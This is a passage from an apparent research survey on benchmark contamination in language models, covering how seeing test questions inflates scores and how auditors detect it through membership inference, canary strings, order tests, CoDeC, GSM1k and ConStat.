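The gains may look small for answers that the adapters had seen 64 times. One likely reason is that Singh reduced the adapters' influence during testing, with scale settings between 0.28 and 0.44. Singh also generated the Gemma SQL answers at a high temperature of 1.8. Other settings would presumably have produced different gains, so the experiment is better evidence that exposure raises scores than of how much a natural leak would raise them. Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so the margins of error do not include variation between training runs.

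### Why rewording removed one gain and not the other

Rewording the problems eliminated the gains in the MATH experiment but not those in *LeakScale*. One difference is that the MATH models memorised long solutions, and the only cue for each was the text of its problem, which rewording changed. In *LeakScale*, the cue included a code, and every version of a question kept the same code, options and answer. Renaming the fields still cut the gain by about half or more in two of the four cases, so the code was not the only cue. Rewording a benchmark therefore removes the advantage of having seen the questions only if it removes the cue that the model relies on.

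A faint memory of a test question is more useful when the question is multiple-choice. It can raise a model's chance of picking the right answer from 25% to 30%, but it is not enough for the model to recall a solution of several hundred tokens.

The studies also trained their models differently. Schaeffer and colleagues mixed the problems into pretraining, so their models also learned the exact wording of each problem. Singh fine-tuned the adapters on the answers alone and presented each in two formats, which encouraged the model to connect the answer with the code and rely less on the surrounding words.

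Finally, the *LeakScale* models were about 20 to 90 times larger than the largest MATH model and had already completed their ordinary training, so they could presumably recognise a paraphrase as the same request. Olmo 3, which did better on new murder mysteries after fine-tuning on rewritten ones, was also capable before the experiment. None of these experiments varied the material, the training method and the model size separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

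### Larger models and the same exposure

Larger models usually gain more from the same exposure. In the translation experiment, inflation was on average 2.5 times as large for the 8-billion-parameter model as for the 1-billion-parameter one. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question raised scores by 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. Larger models also benefited more in the MATH experiment, even though the same number of copies made up a smaller share of their training data. *LeakScale* reports mixed results, with Gemma gaining over three times as much as the smaller Mistral on SQL but less on Python.

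The translation models and the models trained on 7 billion tokens had something else in common. Within each experiment, models of all sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter and therefore less opportunity to forget. Bordt and colleagues also ran a version in which the amount of text grew in proportion to the model. These are the accuracies:

| Parameters | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
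|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

As models scale, the gap between scores on seen and unseen questions can widen for lightly exposed questions and narrow for heavily exposed ones. With four copies of each seen question in the training data, the gap grows from 6 to 16 points and then levels off. With 144 copies, it shrinks from 54 to 43 points. All four models get about 96% of the questions copied 144 times right, so only the score on unseen questions has much room to rise.

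In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) studied ordinary web text instead of test questions. They trained models with 14, 31 and 59 million parameters on the same billion tokens for up to 32 passes and compared the loss on that text with the loss on unseen text. The gap widened with every increase in passes, and faster in the larger models. But these models are tiny, the gap is in loss, not test scores, and the larger models again had less text per parameter.

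In other runs by Chai and Xiong with a fixed billion tokens, the number of passes that gave the lowest loss on new text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew with the model, the best number stayed at about 4. They also found that a model can have a small gap and still generalise poorly. Repeating each portion of the data eight times in a row, instead of making eight passes through all of it, almost eliminated the gap in a 511-million-parameter model but made its predictions of new text worse.

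Dilution seems to depend on the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, and Bordt and colleagues found that it needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget to the same degree. Mid-sized models trained on huge amounts of text may therefore be better protected from contamination than the largest models. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 70B would get less than twice the Chinchilla amount, and at that level even 12 copies of the test questions had a clear effect on a small model.

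Applying these results to current leading models means extrapolating from much smaller ones. Llama 3 405B, an open model from 2024, is about 1,200 times the size of the largest model in the MATH experiment, 250 times the size of the largest that Bordt and colleagues trained from scratch and 50 times the size of the larger translation model. The 31-billion-parameter model in *LeakScale* is the closest in size, but Singh exposed it to test questions only through fine-tuning. None of the experiments included reinforcement learning. Current leading models can also solve most MATH problems without having seen them, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot show how contamination interacts with real reasoning ability.

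## Detecting exposure from a model's behaviour

Researchers who train a model know which test questions it has seen. Outsiders usually can't search a released model's training data, so their only evidence is its behaviour. Some companies return only the generated text, and others also return the probability of each token. If the weights are public, anyone can compute these probabilities and also examine the numbers inside the model as it processes a text.

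### Scoring a single text

Training on a text lowers a model's loss on it, so an unusually low loss suggests exposure. But any competent model has a low loss on a stock phrase or legal notice, whether or not it was trained on the particular document being tested.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, tried to get around this with a method called Min-K% Prob, which averages the log probabilities of only the *k*% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. In the problem about Janet's ducks, any model can predict many of the small words, but few would predict "ducks" after "Janet's" without having seen the problem.

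Suppose a text has ten tokens, and a model gives eight of them a probability of 90% whether or not it was trained on the text. The other two get 1% and 2% if the text is new, and 30% and 40% if it was in the training data. With *k* = 20, the score depends only on those two tokens, and is −4.3 for the new text and −1.1 for the text in the training data.

Researchers usually grade such methods by AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen seen text as more likely to have been seen than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On a test set built by Shi and colleagues, Min-K% had a 7.4% higher AUC than the best earlier method, and it worked better on longer texts and larger models. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% still tends to flag unseen texts made up of common words. A later version,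 Min-K%++, compares each token's probability with those of all the alternatives, but closed models do not provide all of these probabilities.

### The order of the questions

A benchmark's questions usually appear in a fixed order in the published file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer it. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test, which needs token probabilities but no training data:

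1. Join the questions in the published order into one long text, and compute the probability that the model gives it.
2. Shuffle the questions 99 times, and compute the probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that are more probable than the published one, add one, and divide by 100.

The test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had not seen the file. The p-value is 0.01 if no shuffled version is more probable than the published one, and 0.05 if four are. For a model that has not seen the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it comes first only 1% of the time. Few other detection methods have a known false-alarm rate.

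With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which is weak evidence if the auditor is checking dozens of models and benchmarks. Oren and colleagues therefore also divided each benchmark into 50 blocks. Within each block, they measured how much more probable the published order was than the average shuffled order, then tested whether the average of the 50 differences was above zero. This version can produce tiny p-values from a few dozen shuffles per block.

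They checked both versions on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten small test sets. Both versions detected all seven test sets that appeared ten or more times in the training data, but none of the three that appeared once. The block version gave p-values below one in a billion for the seven it detected. In another run, with one to seven copies of each test set, detection became reliable at around four copies.

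Oren and colleagues then tested four open models on eight public benchmarks and used a fifth model, trained only on biomedical papers, as a control. The clearest sign of contamination was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on the easier part of ARC. Because they ran almost 40 tests, they treat this result as borderline.

The test detects exposure only if the model was trained on many questions one after another in their published order. Questions scattered across forum posts would not give the model a preference for that order, so the test would miss them. It can also produce false positives if the order is not arbitrary, as Oren and colleagues suspected of at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU.

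### Recitation and canary strings

If a company provides only a model's text output, an auditor can ask the model to recite the test. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, give a model the beginning of a benchmark item and ask it to write the rest, once naming the benchmark and the split (such as "test") and once without naming them. A good model could guess the ending of many items, so they check whether naming the benchmark brings the output closer to the original. In one example, GPT-4 reproduced the ending exactly when the request named the benchmark, but not otherwise.

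An exact reproduction of a long, unpredictable passage is persuasive evidence that the model saw it in training. If the model fails to reproduce the passage, that is only weak evidence that it didn't see it. Magar and Schwartz found that a model can benefit from exposure more than you would expect from how much it can recite.

Benchmark makers can prepare for an audit by putting a canary string, a long random code, in their files. A model that was not trained on the files should, on average, assign the canary no higher probability than other random codes of the same form. An auditor can generate 999 such codes and compare their probabilities with the canary's. Without exposure, the canary would rank first only one time in a thousand. The string also lets developers find and remove the files before training. But the string doesn't help with copies that omit it, such as a single question pasted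 into a blog post.

### Pooling evidence from a whole benchmark

Pooling results from many questions can reveal exposure that is too faint to detect from one. Suppose exposure lowers the loss on each question by only a tenth of the standard deviation across questions. This effect would be undetectable on a single question, but the average losses on 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen questions would differ by about 2.2 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on large language models only when it pools many documents in this way.

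Dataset inference compares the suspect items with a reference set of similar items that the model cannot have seen. The auditor computes several scores, such as loss and Min-K%, for every item and uses half of each set to learn which combination of scores best separates the two. A statistical test on the other half then shows whether the scores suggest that the model was trained on the suspect items. The method needs token probabilities, and it depends heavily on the reference set. If the reference items are harder or differ in style, that difference alone can make it look as if the model has seen the suspect items.

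Post-hoc dataset inference replaces the reference set with synthetic text. The auditor trains a small model on some of the suspect documents and uses it to write new endings for others. The auditor then trains one classifier to tell real endings from synthetic ones by their text alone, and another that also uses the audited model's loss and similar scores. If the second classifier does better, the audited model was presumably trained on the real endings.

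*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes CoDeC, a method that needs no reference set. For each item, the auditor computes the average log probability of its tokens, first on its own and then with another item from the same dataset placed in front. The extra item usually raises this average if the model has not trained on the dataset, because it shows the style and format. If the model has trained on the dataset, the extra item adds little information and may disrupt what the model has memorised. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items whose average falls, so a fall in 850 out of 1,000 items gives a score of 85%.

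Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets in their tests scored below 20%, although some reached 60%, for instance because their items were too varied for an extra one to help. Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.76 for loss and 0.79 for Min-K%. However, the seen datasets included parts of large pretraining collections, while the unseen ones were recent benchmarks, news and websites, so the two groups differed in more than exposure. Stronger evidence comes from fine-tuning four models on various datasets, which raised the score above 90% each time.

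A high CoDeC score does not prove that the test itself was in the training data. Fine-tuning a model on part of MMLU also raised its CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not seen. Zawalski and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since closely related training data can inflate benchmark results too. But CoDeC therefore cannot distinguish a developer who trained on a benchmark's published training questions, as the makers of GSM8K intended, from one who trained on its test questions.

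### Why single texts are so hard to classify

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five common membership inference methods on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. For most methods and most kinds of text, the results were close to guessing.

It is hard to tell from a large language model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. One reason is that these models train on an enormous amount of text and see most of it about once, so each document has only a small effect on the model. Another is that seen and unseen texts overlap. A news article missing from the training data may share whole sentences with one that is included, which makes it unclear whether the missing article counts as unseen.

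Puerto and colleagues say that the earlier methods that appeared to work well usually did so because the experiments allowed shortcuts. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) measured how large such a shortcut can be in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*. In six of their comparisons, the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and a classifier that used only the texts, not the model, could tell them apart with an AUC of about 0.95. A high AUC in such an experiment is therefore no evidence that a method detects exposure.

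Better methods might detect exposure more reliably. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) applied one of the strongest known methods, which requires training many additional models for comparison. They used models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and more than 20 billion tokens of text. The method worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outside auditor could not afford to train the comparison models needed to test a leading commercial model this way.

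Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that the problem goes beyond weak methods. They consider a writer who wants to prove in a lawsuit that a company trained a model on a particular text. A convincing proof needs a low false-positive rate, and to measure that rate the writer must know how the method would respond to the same model trained without the text. Nobody outside the company can know this, because it would mean retraining the model. Texts that the model did not train on are not a reliable substitute, since they may be harder to predict for other reasons.

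Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: canaries, watermarks hidden in the training text, and getting the model to reproduce the data. A canary is a string chosen at random from many equally likely ones, so whoever planted it knows how a model that never saw it would behave. The order test has the same advantage if the benchmark's makers shuffled its questions before publishing it, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

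### 335 audits with known answers

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested the three pooled methods under conditions closer to a real audit. They applied the methods to 25 models of up to 27 billion parameters, using benchmark-sized datasets. In 335 of the evaluations, they knew whether the model had trained on the data. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of these, or 60%.

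| Models and data | Dataset inference | Post-hoc dataset inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, on parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, on GSM8K, MMLU and DROP | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, on medical exam questions | 18 of 28 | | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, on fine-tuning data | 47 of 66 | | 35 of 66 |

The three methods' combined accuracy of 60% is lower than an auditor would get by always answering "not trained", because the model had not trained on the data in at least 214 of the 335 cases (64%). The count slightly understates CoDeC's performance, because it treats CoDeC scores between 60% and 80%, which are inconclusive, as wrong answers.

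Dataset inference worked well on Pythia, where the Pile's test portion served as an unseen and closely matched reference set. Its only errors were on web pages, where it failed to detect the training data at any of the four model sizes. The results were worse for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had trained it on GSM8K's training questions but not on those of MMLU or DROP. Dataset inference correctly flagged GSM8K, but it also flagged the other two at all three model sizes. This is probably because their published training and test questions differ in difficulty or style, and the method treated this difference as evidence of exposure. An auditor would naturally compare a benchmark's training and test questions in this way, so such false alarms could easily occur in practice.

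The same method also failed to detect some real exposure. It found no signal for the training questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, in any of the seven medical models, although all seven had trained on them. In the Polish models, it often missed fine-tuning data, for which only 1,150 to 1,600 examples per set were available.

Post-hoc dataset inference failed because 2,000 documents are too few to train a convincing generator. A classifier could tell the real endings from the synthetic ones by their text with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, so the audited model's scores added little information. When Zarzecki and colleagues used a generator trained on nearly the full data, that AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and correct results on Pythia rose from 12 to 23 of 32. But no ordinary benchmark contains that much text. The method did well on OLMo 2 mostly because of the mix of cases. It almost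 always gave a negative answer, and 12 of the 15 correct answers were negative.

CoDeC flagged every part of the Pile, including the test portions Pythia had not seen. It could not distinguish two halves of the same dataset, as expected of a method that responds to style and format. Average CoDeC scores across many datasets were highest for pretraining data, lower for fine-tuning data and lowest for benchmarks the model had not trained on, but individual datasets often did not follow this pattern.

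The scores also fell as the OLMo 2 models got larger, even on questions the models had trained on. Zawalski and colleagues had earlier applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models and found very low scores for the largest ones, which they took as a sign that large models generalise more and memorise less. Given the OLMo 2 result, those low scores could equally mean that CoDeC is less sensitive to exposure in large models.

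Zarzecki and colleagues also applied dataset inference and CoDeC to three families of models whose training data are not public: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Gemma 3 had the lowest CoDeC scores and was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on GSM8K, so they infer that Google probably did not train it on GSM8K's training questions. This inference calls for caution because, in their own results, the same methods had missed known training data in other models.

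### How many items an audit needs

An audit that finds nothing may mean that the benchmark is clean or that the test had too little power, which is the probability of detecting contamination when it is present. Shihab and colleagues worked out how power depends on the number of items *m*, the share α of them that the model has seen, and the separation *e*. Separation is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores.

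If a share α of the items is exposed, the benchmark's average score moves by α × *e* standard deviations. Chance moves the average of *m* items by about 1/√*m* standard deviations. An audit can therefore detect contamination only if α × *e* × √*m* is large enough. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, it has to be about 2.486, which gives

*m* ≈ (2.486 / (α × *e*))².

An auditor needs (2.486 / 0.05)², or about 2,470, items to detect exposure of a tenth of a benchmark with a separation of 0.5. Halving the exposed share quadruples the number of items needed. A test with 198 items can detect exposure only if it affects more than about 35% of them. The table gives the smallest exposed share that an audit would detect with 80% power.

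| Separation | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Not detectable | Not detectable | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

These figures assume that the auditor knows how clean items score on average. In practice, the auditor has to estimate this average from a limited reference set, which adds error. With 250 reference items and a separation of 0.5, no audit could reliably detect exposure below about 31%, however many suspect items it used.

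Shihab and colleagues measured some separations directly by continuing the training of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on text that included reading-comprehension questions, each repeated four times, and comparing it with a copy trained without them. The separation was about 1.0 for exact questions with answers, 0.7 for paraphrases and 0.4 for questions with the words shuffled. Training on the answers alone left no measurable trace.

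The result for paraphrases is encouraging, since a search for matching words would miss most of them. But the model was small and the exposure was recent. The separation would probably be much smaller for a leading model exposed to a question early in pretraining, because later training tends to erase the effect.

The formula was also unreliable when it prescribed small audits. In nine comparisons that passed checks for shortcuts, it gave audit sizes of 14 to 72 items, but the actual power was only 1% to 74%, below the intended 80%. An audit typically needed about 1.7 times as many items as the formula gave. This is probably because the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor for small samples, though Shihab and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They recommend simulating the planned test on items with known exposure instead. In eight of the nine comparisons, this gave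 audits with a power of 79% to 92%. In the ninth, where the formula's audit had a power of 1%, simulation did not identify an adequate size.

For audits of several hundred items, the formula's predictions were within a factor of two of the observed requirement, so 2,470 is a reasonable rough estimate. All of these calculations require items that the model is known to have seen and comparable items that it is known not to have seen. An outside auditor of a closed model rarely has either, and so usually cannot tell how strong the evidence from a negative result is.

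### "No evidence found" and "clean"

Suppose an auditor checks a benchmark of 500 questions, 50 of which have leaked, with a separation of 0.5. By the same approximation, the audit would miss the leak about 70% of the time. If exposure raised accuracy on the leaked questions by 30 percentage points, the model's overall score would rise by three points, which could change its ranking. If the audit missed the leak, a report of "no evidence of contamination" would be accurate but could easily mislead readers.

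Oren and colleagues state that a high p-value is not direct evidence that a model is uncontaminated, so they use a model they trained themselves to estimate how much contamination their test could detect. They conclude that most of the benchmarks probably appeared no more than two to ten times in the open models' training data. However, their own model was trained on only 20 billion tokens, and the same number of copies would be harder to detect in a model trained on a hundred times as many.

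Shihab and colleagues also tried to give auditors a guaranteed lower limit on the exposed share, such as "at least 10% of this benchmark leaked". The guarantee is mathematically valid, but the limit was never above zero in their experiments. Certifying an exposed share of 10% to 20% would have required between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group.

Evidence that a model saw a benchmark does not show how much the exposure raised its score. A method called ConStat tries to estimate this by comparing scores across related benchmarks. Developers who want to hide contamination can also defeat detection methods.

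### Detection after reinforcement learning

Most of these methods look for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability. Pretraining and fine-tuning leave this trace because they directly raise the probability of the training text. Reinforcement learning does not, because it rewards the model's own successful attempts and may never expose the model to a reference solution.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, looked for a different trace. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model settle on one way of solving a problem. They suspected that this habit would be stronger on problems from the training set, and devised a test called Self-Critique:

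1. The model solves the problem, always choosing its most likely next token. The auditor records the entropy at each step, which measures how uncertain the model is about that token. Entropy is zero if the model is sure of the next token and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two.
2. The auditor shows the model its own solution and asks for a different one, again recording the entropy at each step.
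3. The auditor compares the two sequences of entropies. If they are very similar, the model has probably stuck to the same path despite the request, which suggests that it trained on the problem.

The score for two solutions is their cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. For example, if solutions of 400 and 500 tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

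Tao and colleagues tested Self-Critique by adding half the problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, to a large set of reinforcement-learning problems. They also used two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle, which could not have been in the models' pretraining data. Existing methods did little better than chance at identifying which problems the models had trained on. Self-Critique improved the AUC by up to 30%.

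The largest models in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the mathematics results rest on a small sample because each AIME has few problems. Tao and colleagues describe the auditor as seeing only the model's outputs, but computing entropy requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which many companies do not provide. They also found that a model can produce similar solutions to a problem it has never seen, so similarity does not prove exposure. A problem with only one sensible solution might well be mistaken for one the model has seen.

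### What full access adds

Auditors with a model's weights can do somewhat better. Entrants in the 2026 Poisoned Chalice competition had to determine whether a language model had trained on particular code files, and could use any information inside the model. Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026), who report the results in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, gave entrants labelled files for developing their methods on StarCoder2, an open coding model. They then tested the entries on new files and on Mellum, a model they had kept back.

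The organisers tried to remove shortcuts from the data by training a simple classifier to recognise seen files from their words and keeping only the files it misclassified. This removes the obvious pattern but may create the reverse one, since the remaining seen files are those that resemble unseen ones. A method trained on the labelled files might have learned to use this reverse pattern.

Only two teams submitted entries. The winner, SERSEM, gives little weight to predictable code and more to what individual programmers write, such as comments, long variable names and notes marked "TODO". It uses values from inside the model as well as the final probabilities, and reached an AUC of 0.773 on StarCoder2 and 0.753 on Mellum. The other entry and the standard methods, all based on probabilities, scored between 0.56 and 0.61.

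An AUC of 0.77 means that, given one seen and one unseen file, SERSEM would rank them in the wrong order 23% of the time. Katzy and colleagues note that being nearly certain about each flagged file would require a threshold so strict that few files would be flagged. The method could still be useful for pooling evidence across many files.

### Auditing models that return only text

The leading commercial models are the hardest to audit, because many of them provide few token probabilities or none. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapt the idea behind CoDeC to these models. They give a model the beginning of a document and ask for the next token, with and without similar documents placed before it. They count how often the added documents change a prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The contamination score is the share of these changes that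 go from right to wrong.

For one patent text that Pythia had trained on, the extra documents corrected two predictions and spoiled 11, a score of 85%. For a patent text from 2025, which could not have been in its training data, they corrected ten and spoiled one, a score of 9%.

Only about a tenth of positions change, so checking every token would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions per document from passages that share wording with the extra documents. This takes at most 3,200 queries for 100 documents.

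On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 0.952, almost the same as CoDeC's 0.961 on the same test. Asking the models to continue a text word for word gave an AUC of only 0.732. As in the tests of CoDeC, the unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones, so differences in content may explain part of the separation.

The method did not work on five commercial-scale models. Lau and colleagues compared older datasets with texts from 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the researchers expected to be in the training data had scores close to those of the new texts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly replied to the text as an assistant instead of continuing it, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions.

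Stronger models may also be harder to audit. If a model already predicts nearly every token of a familiar kind of text, extra documents can correct few errors, and the score depends on a handful of changes. MMLU scored no higher than the new texts on any of the five models. Because MMLU has circulated so widely online, the method probably failed to detect exposure there, and Lau and colleagues attribute the weak signal to this lack of sensitivity. Their method also requires the auditor to write the first words of the model's reply, which some companies no longer allow with their newer models.

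## Comparisons of old tests with newly written ones

An auditor who cannot tell whether a model saw a benchmark can write new questions of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the two sets. This requires only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable. A lower score on the new questions may be due to exposure to the old ones, but the new questions may also be harder, as the new images probably were in the ImageNet replication.

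### How GSM1k copied GSM8K

The best-known comparison of this kind for language models comes from the company Scale AI. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describe GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that imitate GSM8K. One asks how much a guitarist spends on strings in a year if three break each week and each costs $3 (the answer is $468). The team built the set as follows:

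1. They estimated how many steps each GSM8K problem takes by counting the calculations in its published solution.
2. They showed paid writers three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and asked for a new one with the same number. Writers could use only basic arithmetic and no language models.
3. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. This left 1,419 of the original 2,108 problems, and a further audit left 1,375.
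4. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and models find large numbers harder. The team therefore dropped another 170 problems to match the sizes of the answers.

Three checks tested whether GSM1k was as hard as GSM8K. Nineteen people looked at groups of four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, and picked out the new one 22% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.1 on GSM8K and 4.4 on GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K's publication, scored about the same on both sets.

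These checks make a large difference in difficulty unlikely, but they could miss a difference of two or three points. The timed test is based on about 60 solved problems from each set, and the largest version of GPT-2 solved less than 1% of either set. If the sets do differ, GSM1k is probably easier, and the drops in score would have been larger if the two sets were equally hard.

### Which models dropped

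Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models, the newest from mid-2024. The usual prompt for GSM8K shows the model five solved problems from the benchmark's training set. They also tried a prompt with example problems from elsewhere and a different answer format. The table shows some results from the final version of the paper. The largest drop in that version was 8 points.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the second prompt |
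|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
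| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

With sets of this size, chance alone can produce a gap of about 4 points for a model that solves half the problems, and about 2 points for one that solves 90%, so a consistent pattern across a family of models is better evidence than a single result. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, so these models had not merely memorised answers.

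The choice of prompt can greatly change a single model's result. DeepSeek-Math solved 19% of GSM8K with the usual prompt and 76% with the second prompt, presumably because the scoring program had marked many correct answers wrong for their format when the usual prompt was used. Its gap went from −3 points to +6. The gap for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, went from 0.5 points to 3.5. Zhang and colleagues report that the same families stand out with either prompt, but the size of any one model's gap is uncertain.

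### Likelihood and the size of the drop

If memorising GSM8K caused the drops, the models with the largest drops should also assign the highest probability to its text. Zhang and colleagues computed the average log probability per character that each open model gave to the GSM8K test set. The rank correlation between this log probability and the drop was 0.36 (*p* = 0.03), where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically. This supports memorisation as one cause, but the correlation is modest.

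Several models did not fit the pattern. GSM8K was most predictable for the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B and least predictable for the base version, yet both had drops of 2 to 3 points. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although GSM8K was relatively unpredictable for it. Its developers trained it with a reward model that judges each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rewards leaked information about the right steps. GSM8K was predictable for the Llemma models, and their published training data contain a few of its problems, but they showed almost no drop. A developer can also produce a gap even if no test problems leaked into the training data, by collecting training data similar to GSM8K or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it.

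Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gaps of the strongest models. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. The researchers favor the second explanation because Mistral Large showed no gap while the smaller Mistral models did, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for only one model. Their reasoning is reasonable, but it rests on one model, and the gap for Mistral Medium was only slightly larger than chance could produce.

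GSM1k can provide little evidence about newer models. A model that solves 93% of the new problems, as GPT-4o did in 2024, cannot score more than 7 points higher on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this and promised to publish the full set by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Evidence about later models has to come from harder questions, which are difficult to match as closely to an existing test.

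### Correcting for difficulty with reference models

If two tests cannot be made equally hard, other models can show how much harder one of them is. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turn this idea into a statistical test:

1. The auditor chooses a second test to compare with the original. It can be a reworded version of the original, a set of new questions of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same task.
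2. A set of reference models takes both tests. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20, plus an imaginary model that guesses at random.
3. The auditor pairs the lowest score on the second test with the lowest on the original, the next lowest with the next lowest, and so on, and fits a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve converts a score on the second test into an expected score on the original.
4. The suspect model takes both tests. Its estimated inflation is its actual score on the original minus its expected score.
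5. The auditor repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of the models and questions, to see whether chance could explain the result.

For example, suppose the suspect model scores 60% on the second test, and the curve converts this to 37% on the original. If the model scores 72% on the original, the estimated inflation is 35 points. Comparing the two scores directly would give 12 points. The curve also accounts for differences between the tests that vary with ability, which subtracting a fixed number of points would not.

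Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by its effect. They call a model contaminated if its score is too high compared with other models and the advantage does not carry over to the second test. A model that saw every question but gained nothing from it does not count as contaminated under this definition, but a model chosen from hundreds of candidates because it happened to score well does.

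They tested ConStat on 61 models that they had deliberately fine-tuned on half of a benchmark's questions, either in the original wording or reworded. ConStat flagged 60 of the models when the second test consisted of newly generated questions. Its estimates also closely matched the gap between scores on the trained and untrained halves. That gap is an imperfect measure because training on one half of a benchmark can also raise the score on the other, as it did with MuSR. ConStat would miss such a gain if the second test consisted of similar new questions, but a different benchmark for the same task could reveal it.

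Comparing scores on two different benchmarks can make a difference in format look like contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with MathQA and estimated inflation of 39 points for Phi-2 and 19 for Phi-3 Mini. But GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA was set up to require a single-letter answer. The researchers suspect the Phi models had learned to reason in writing and could not use this skill on MathQA, which would not be contamination in any ordinary sense.

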